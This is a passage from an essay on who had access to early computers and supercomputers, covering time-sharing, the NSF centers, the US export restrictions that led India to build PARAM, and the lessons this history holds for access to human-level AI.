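| Universities | 0 | 4 |

Defense and aerospace had 84 percent of the 701s and 43 percent of the supercomputers. Five of the eight supercomputers in the row for other companies belonged to oil companies, which used them to find oil and manage their fields. Another belonged to Digital Productions, a computer graphics company, at a time when almost no American university had a supercomputer.

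### Sharing a machine or using a cheaper one

Many more people used computers than these lists suggest, because people could use machines they didn't own. Scientists who consulted for a weapons laboratory could sometimes run their own problems there. MANIAC, the computer at Los Alamos, did hydrogen bomb calculations first, according to the Nuclear Museum, but in 1952 the physicist Enrico Fermi used it to analyze particle experiments he had done in Chicago. In five minutes, it solved a set of equations that would have taken him weeks by hand. Such access depended on knowing the right people and, usually, having a security clearance.

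Service bureaus were companies that owned computers and ran customers' problems on them, charging by the hour. They were open to anyone who could pay, so a firm with one hard calculation a year could avoid renting a machine and hiring staff to run it.

Time-sharing let people buy computer time in smaller amounts. Each user typed at a terminal, and the computer switched among users many times a second. People at a terminal spend most of their time reading, typing and thinking. If each needs 2 percent of the computer's time, 50 people can share it, and each pays only a fiftieth of the cost. Dartmouth College opened a time-sharing system to its students in 1964, and General Electric was selling the service to businesses a year later.

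Cheaper computers widened access even more. IBM's 650, a slower machine than the 701, rented for about $3,250 a month, and IBM made nearly 2,000 of them. Universities that taught computing courses could get discounts of up to 60 percent and pay as little as about $1,300 a month. The Atomic Energy Commission also helped pay for computing centers at Rice, Illinois and the University of California, Los Angeles.

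But a small share of a computer is not enough for some problems. In a paper for the Lax panel, the astrophysicist Larry Smarr cited a rule attributed to the physicist Edward Teller, that the hardest problems in science take at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. The rule still holds as computers improve, because scientists move on to harder problems. A person with 2 percent of a supercomputer would need to run it continuously for about seven months to get the equivalent of 100 hours on the whole machine.

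### How American universities lost the fastest machines

American scientists had less access to the best computers in 1982 than in the 1960s, although computing had become much cheaper. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) traced this to decisions in the early 1970s. In 1972, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ended its program to pay for university computing facilities. At about the same time, IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department.

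No American campus installed the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, though several foreign universities and research institutes made it available to their researchers. In the next generation, only four of the 42 American supercomputers in the 1982 inventory were at universities, compared with six of the 19 abroad. Germany had three of those six, Britain two and France one. The American universities that bought their own supercomputers took a considerable financial risk.

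Smarr, an astrophysicist, said that because of the shortage, researchers in his field who needed a Cray went to the American weapons laboratories, and some of them stayed. Others went to the Max Planck Institute near Munich, which had a Cray-1 for physics and astrophysics. Even scientists employed at the weapons laboratories could often get more computer time for astrophysics in Munich than at home.

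Visitors might have a few days or a few months to finish a project. They worked 100-hour weeks, with little time to think about or discuss their results, and some couldn't look at their output until they had left. Smarr listed about 60 researchers at the University of Illinois, in fields from chemistry to accounting, who might use a supercomputer if the university had one.

Some of the damage was probably smaller than the difference in speed suggests. The physicist Kenneth Wilson, who won the Nobel Prize in 1982, pointed out to the panel that ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the accuracy. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the spacing between points takes at least eight times as many calculations, so ten times the power makes the grid at most 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2 times finer. In a simulation based on random samples, the same increase in power reduces the error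 by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2. Wilson thought scientists could do much of their work on cheap machines with little loss.

The most demanding work, however, required supercomputers. The mathematicians Keller and Rice warned that in many fields it would soon be impossible to do first-rate research without the best ones. Students were also missing the chance to learn to use them.

Atmospheric science and nuclear fusion were exceptions. In each field, the government paid for a shared computer center. In one year, more than 900 people from 80 institutions used the computers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), many of them remotely. A similar network served fusion researchers. In most other fields, scientists had to buy computer time out of their individual research grants, which also had to cover salaries.

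Scientists lacked access partly for reasons other than a shortage of machines. The supercomputers at the University of Minnesota and Colorado State University had unused computing time. Commercial services also sold time, but academics rarely bought it. Lax attributed this to a lack of funds, the high cost academics expected and poor networks.

Supercomputer time was expensive for one scientist but not for a government. If an owner spread the $8.9 million price of NCAR's Cray over five years and ran it 7,000 hours a year, the machine would cost about $250 an hour, before staff, electricity and profit. The 100 hours in Teller's rule would therefore cost at least $25,000. Wilson proposed grants of $10,000 to $50,000 per researcher for equipment and access to a national network.

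He also proposed a way to ration supercomputers. Every theorist would get as much time as they needed on inexpensive computers. Supercomputers would run only a few projects, each with a whole machine for perhaps a week, after the scientists had done all the preparation they could on cheaper computers. Otherwise, he argued, theorists would use up the capacity of any computer, however powerful, and be waiting in line again.

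Lax recommended a national network and three ways of adding capacity: expanding existing centers, giving more government laboratories supercomputers that outsiders could use, and building regional centers at universities. A federal panel, formed in January 1983, then set up a group to work on access, according to FCCSET's *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983).

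The NSF started by buying time on existing supercomputers. In 1985 and 1986 it opened five centers of its own, at Cornell, Illinois, Princeton, San Diego and Pittsburgh. Smarr ran the Illinois center and Wilson ran the one at Cornell. Scientists applied with research proposals, and those who were accepted used the computers for free. A new network, NSFNET, connected the centers to campuses and later became a main part of the early internet.

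*Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* notes that the Lax report gets credit for these centers, which opened about 13 years after the NSF ended its earlier program. In that time, falling prices brought ordinary computing to nearly every campus, but scientists regained access to the most powerful computers only when the government paid for it.

### Countries that couldn't buy one

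Some countries could not freely buy advanced computers even if they had the money. From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union designed its own computers and, from the late 1960s, copied IBM's System/360 so that it could use Western software, but its computers still fell years behind Western ones.

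In April 1987 the world had about 300 supercomputer installations, all in North America, Western Europe or Japan, according to an article republished by Sikh Heritage Education (1987). That is several times as many as in the 1982 inventory, although the two counts may define a supercomputer differently.

India wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 to forecast the monsoon. The US government refused because it worried about India's close ties to the Soviet Union. In October 1987 it agreed to a $20 million sale of the one-processor X-MP/14 instead. Until then, Cray had sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

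A minister told India's parliament that the smaller computer met the country's needs and used the same technology and processors as the larger one (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987)). If so, the restriction limited the amount of computing power India got more than the type. The closest equivalent today would be letting a country run the best model on only half as many chips.

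According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, the US also imposed strict conditions on the sale and kept the computer under its own security at the forecasting center in New Delhi until 1994. American officials could supervise the computer because it was one large machine in one building.

According to UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, the delays were a major reason India started a national program in 1987 to build its own supercomputers. A new organization, C-DAC, connected many ordinary processors instead of trying to make a few extremely fast ones. It introduced its machine, PARAM, in 1991. One version cost about $350,000, far less than most Crays.

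C-DAC had sold 30 of these machines by 1996, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. Two Russian research institutes were among the early buyers. The restrictions were originally meant to hold Russia back, but they had helped create a new supplier that sold to it.

After a later Cray sale to India fell through, Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin, an opponent of such exports, argued that India's need to build its own supercomputer vindicated the policy (*Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021)). Both had a point, because India lost several years and had to develop a machine it would have preferred to buy, while the United States lost sales and some of its influence.

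India built PARAM, a useful substitute for American supercomputers, in about four years, but it still depended on American technology. Later versions of PARAM used processors from the American companies Sun and IBM, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*. Three decades later, India was still buying the best machines from the United States. In 2018 its two fastest computers were both Crays, and one was at the same forecasting center that had bought the X-MP (Feldman (2018), in *India installs multi petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers*).

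### What the first owners gained

Codebreaking brought the clearest benefit. Colossus let Britain read messages between German commanders during the last year and a half of the war. But a single machine would soon have lost much of its value, because the Germans began changing their cipher's wheel patterns every day instead of every month. In the IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas H. (Tommy) Flowers*, an American naval officer recalled hearing, when he was about to join the codebreakers, that they might never read the cipher again. Two months later, he said, the codebreakers were reading more than ever, partly because they had ordered more Colossi.

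Skilled codebreakers were as necessary as Colossus, which found only some of the settings. They worked out the rest by hand, and other machines decrypted the text. The public didn't learn how Colossus worked until 1983, according to IEEE Spectrum, but the machine's main military value had ended with the German surrender.

In weapons design, the early computers were barely powerful enough to be useful. A simplified hydrogen bomb calculation used 95 percent of ENIAC's capacity, and the full version could not be run until better machines were available six years later. Stretch made a more visible difference because its memory could hold all the data for a two-dimensional weapon simulation. In 1962 this let designers test a weapon, redesign it and test it again within the same series of explosions.

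The resulting lead was short. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union did much of the calculation for its own with weaker computers and large teams of people, but it tested a comparable design three years later and went on to match the United States as a nuclear power. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and China did in 1967.

Businesses gained too, but so did their competitors. Designers using supercomputers produced a wing shape with 40 percent less drag than earlier experiments had achieved, according to Lax. Boeing used such methods to design the wings of its 767, and its European rival Airbus did the same for the A310. The 1982 inventory lists six oil companies, including Shell in Britain. Each could find oil more efficiently, but the other five could buy the same advantage.

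The American computer industry had the longest lead. In 1982 it still dominated the supercomputer market, but the panel expected serious competition from Japan. The computer scientists James Browne and Jacob Schwartz warned that if foreign customers took the first two years' production of a new Japanese machine, American weapons designers could fall two years behind. Japanese computers became the world's fastest several times from 1993 on, but American ones later regained first place. American companies own most of today's AI computing. They stayed ahead over the decades because they kept building new machines and had the government as a reliable customer, not because they had the first machines.

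### How far the comparison applies to AI

This history is most useful for predicting who would get access to human-level AI first. Weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and a few large companies had problems valuable enough to justify almost any price, and the same kinds of buyers could afford human-level AI at $1,000 an hour. The history also suggests that falling prices don't automatically give outsiders access to the best machines. American academics had better computers every year but were still shut out of the best ones for more than a decade.

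The length of that wait is a poor guide to the wait for AI, however. According to NCAR's figures, its Cray was about 75 times as fast as the computer it had used 14 years earlier, an improvement of 75^(1/14) ≈ 1.36 times a year. If the price of a fixed amount of computing fell at that rate, a buyer who could afford only a hundredth of the starting price would wait 15 years. If it fell by a factor of five to ten a year, as AI prices have recently, the wait would be two to three years.

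Early users also had to commit much more money to get started. In 1953 the cheapest way to get a 701 was to pay $15,000 a month and hire programmers. Service bureaus and time-sharing removed that barrier only gradually, while AI companies have sold their models as remote services from the start. Someone with one important question can buy an hour of a model's time and ask the question in ordinary language. This makes occasional use far more likely than it was in the 1950s, as long as the developer is willing to sell and has spare chips.

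But a remote service is easier to take away than a computer that has already been delivered. India's Cray could keep running whatever the US government later decided, whereas foreign users of Anthropic's best models lost access within hours of an export order in June 2026.

A country that obtained the plans for a Cray supercomputer still needed factories, parts and engineers to build one, while someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. If that takes thousands of chips, though, the thief is in much the same position as the institutions that had the Princeton design in the 1940s and still had to pay for the machine.

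The biggest difference may be how much the maker keeps for itself. IBM kept one of its 19 701s and rented out the rest, because it earned its money from customers and a 701 could help only a little with designing the next computer. An AI developer can use a human-level system to help develop its successor, and may find that more profitable than selling it.
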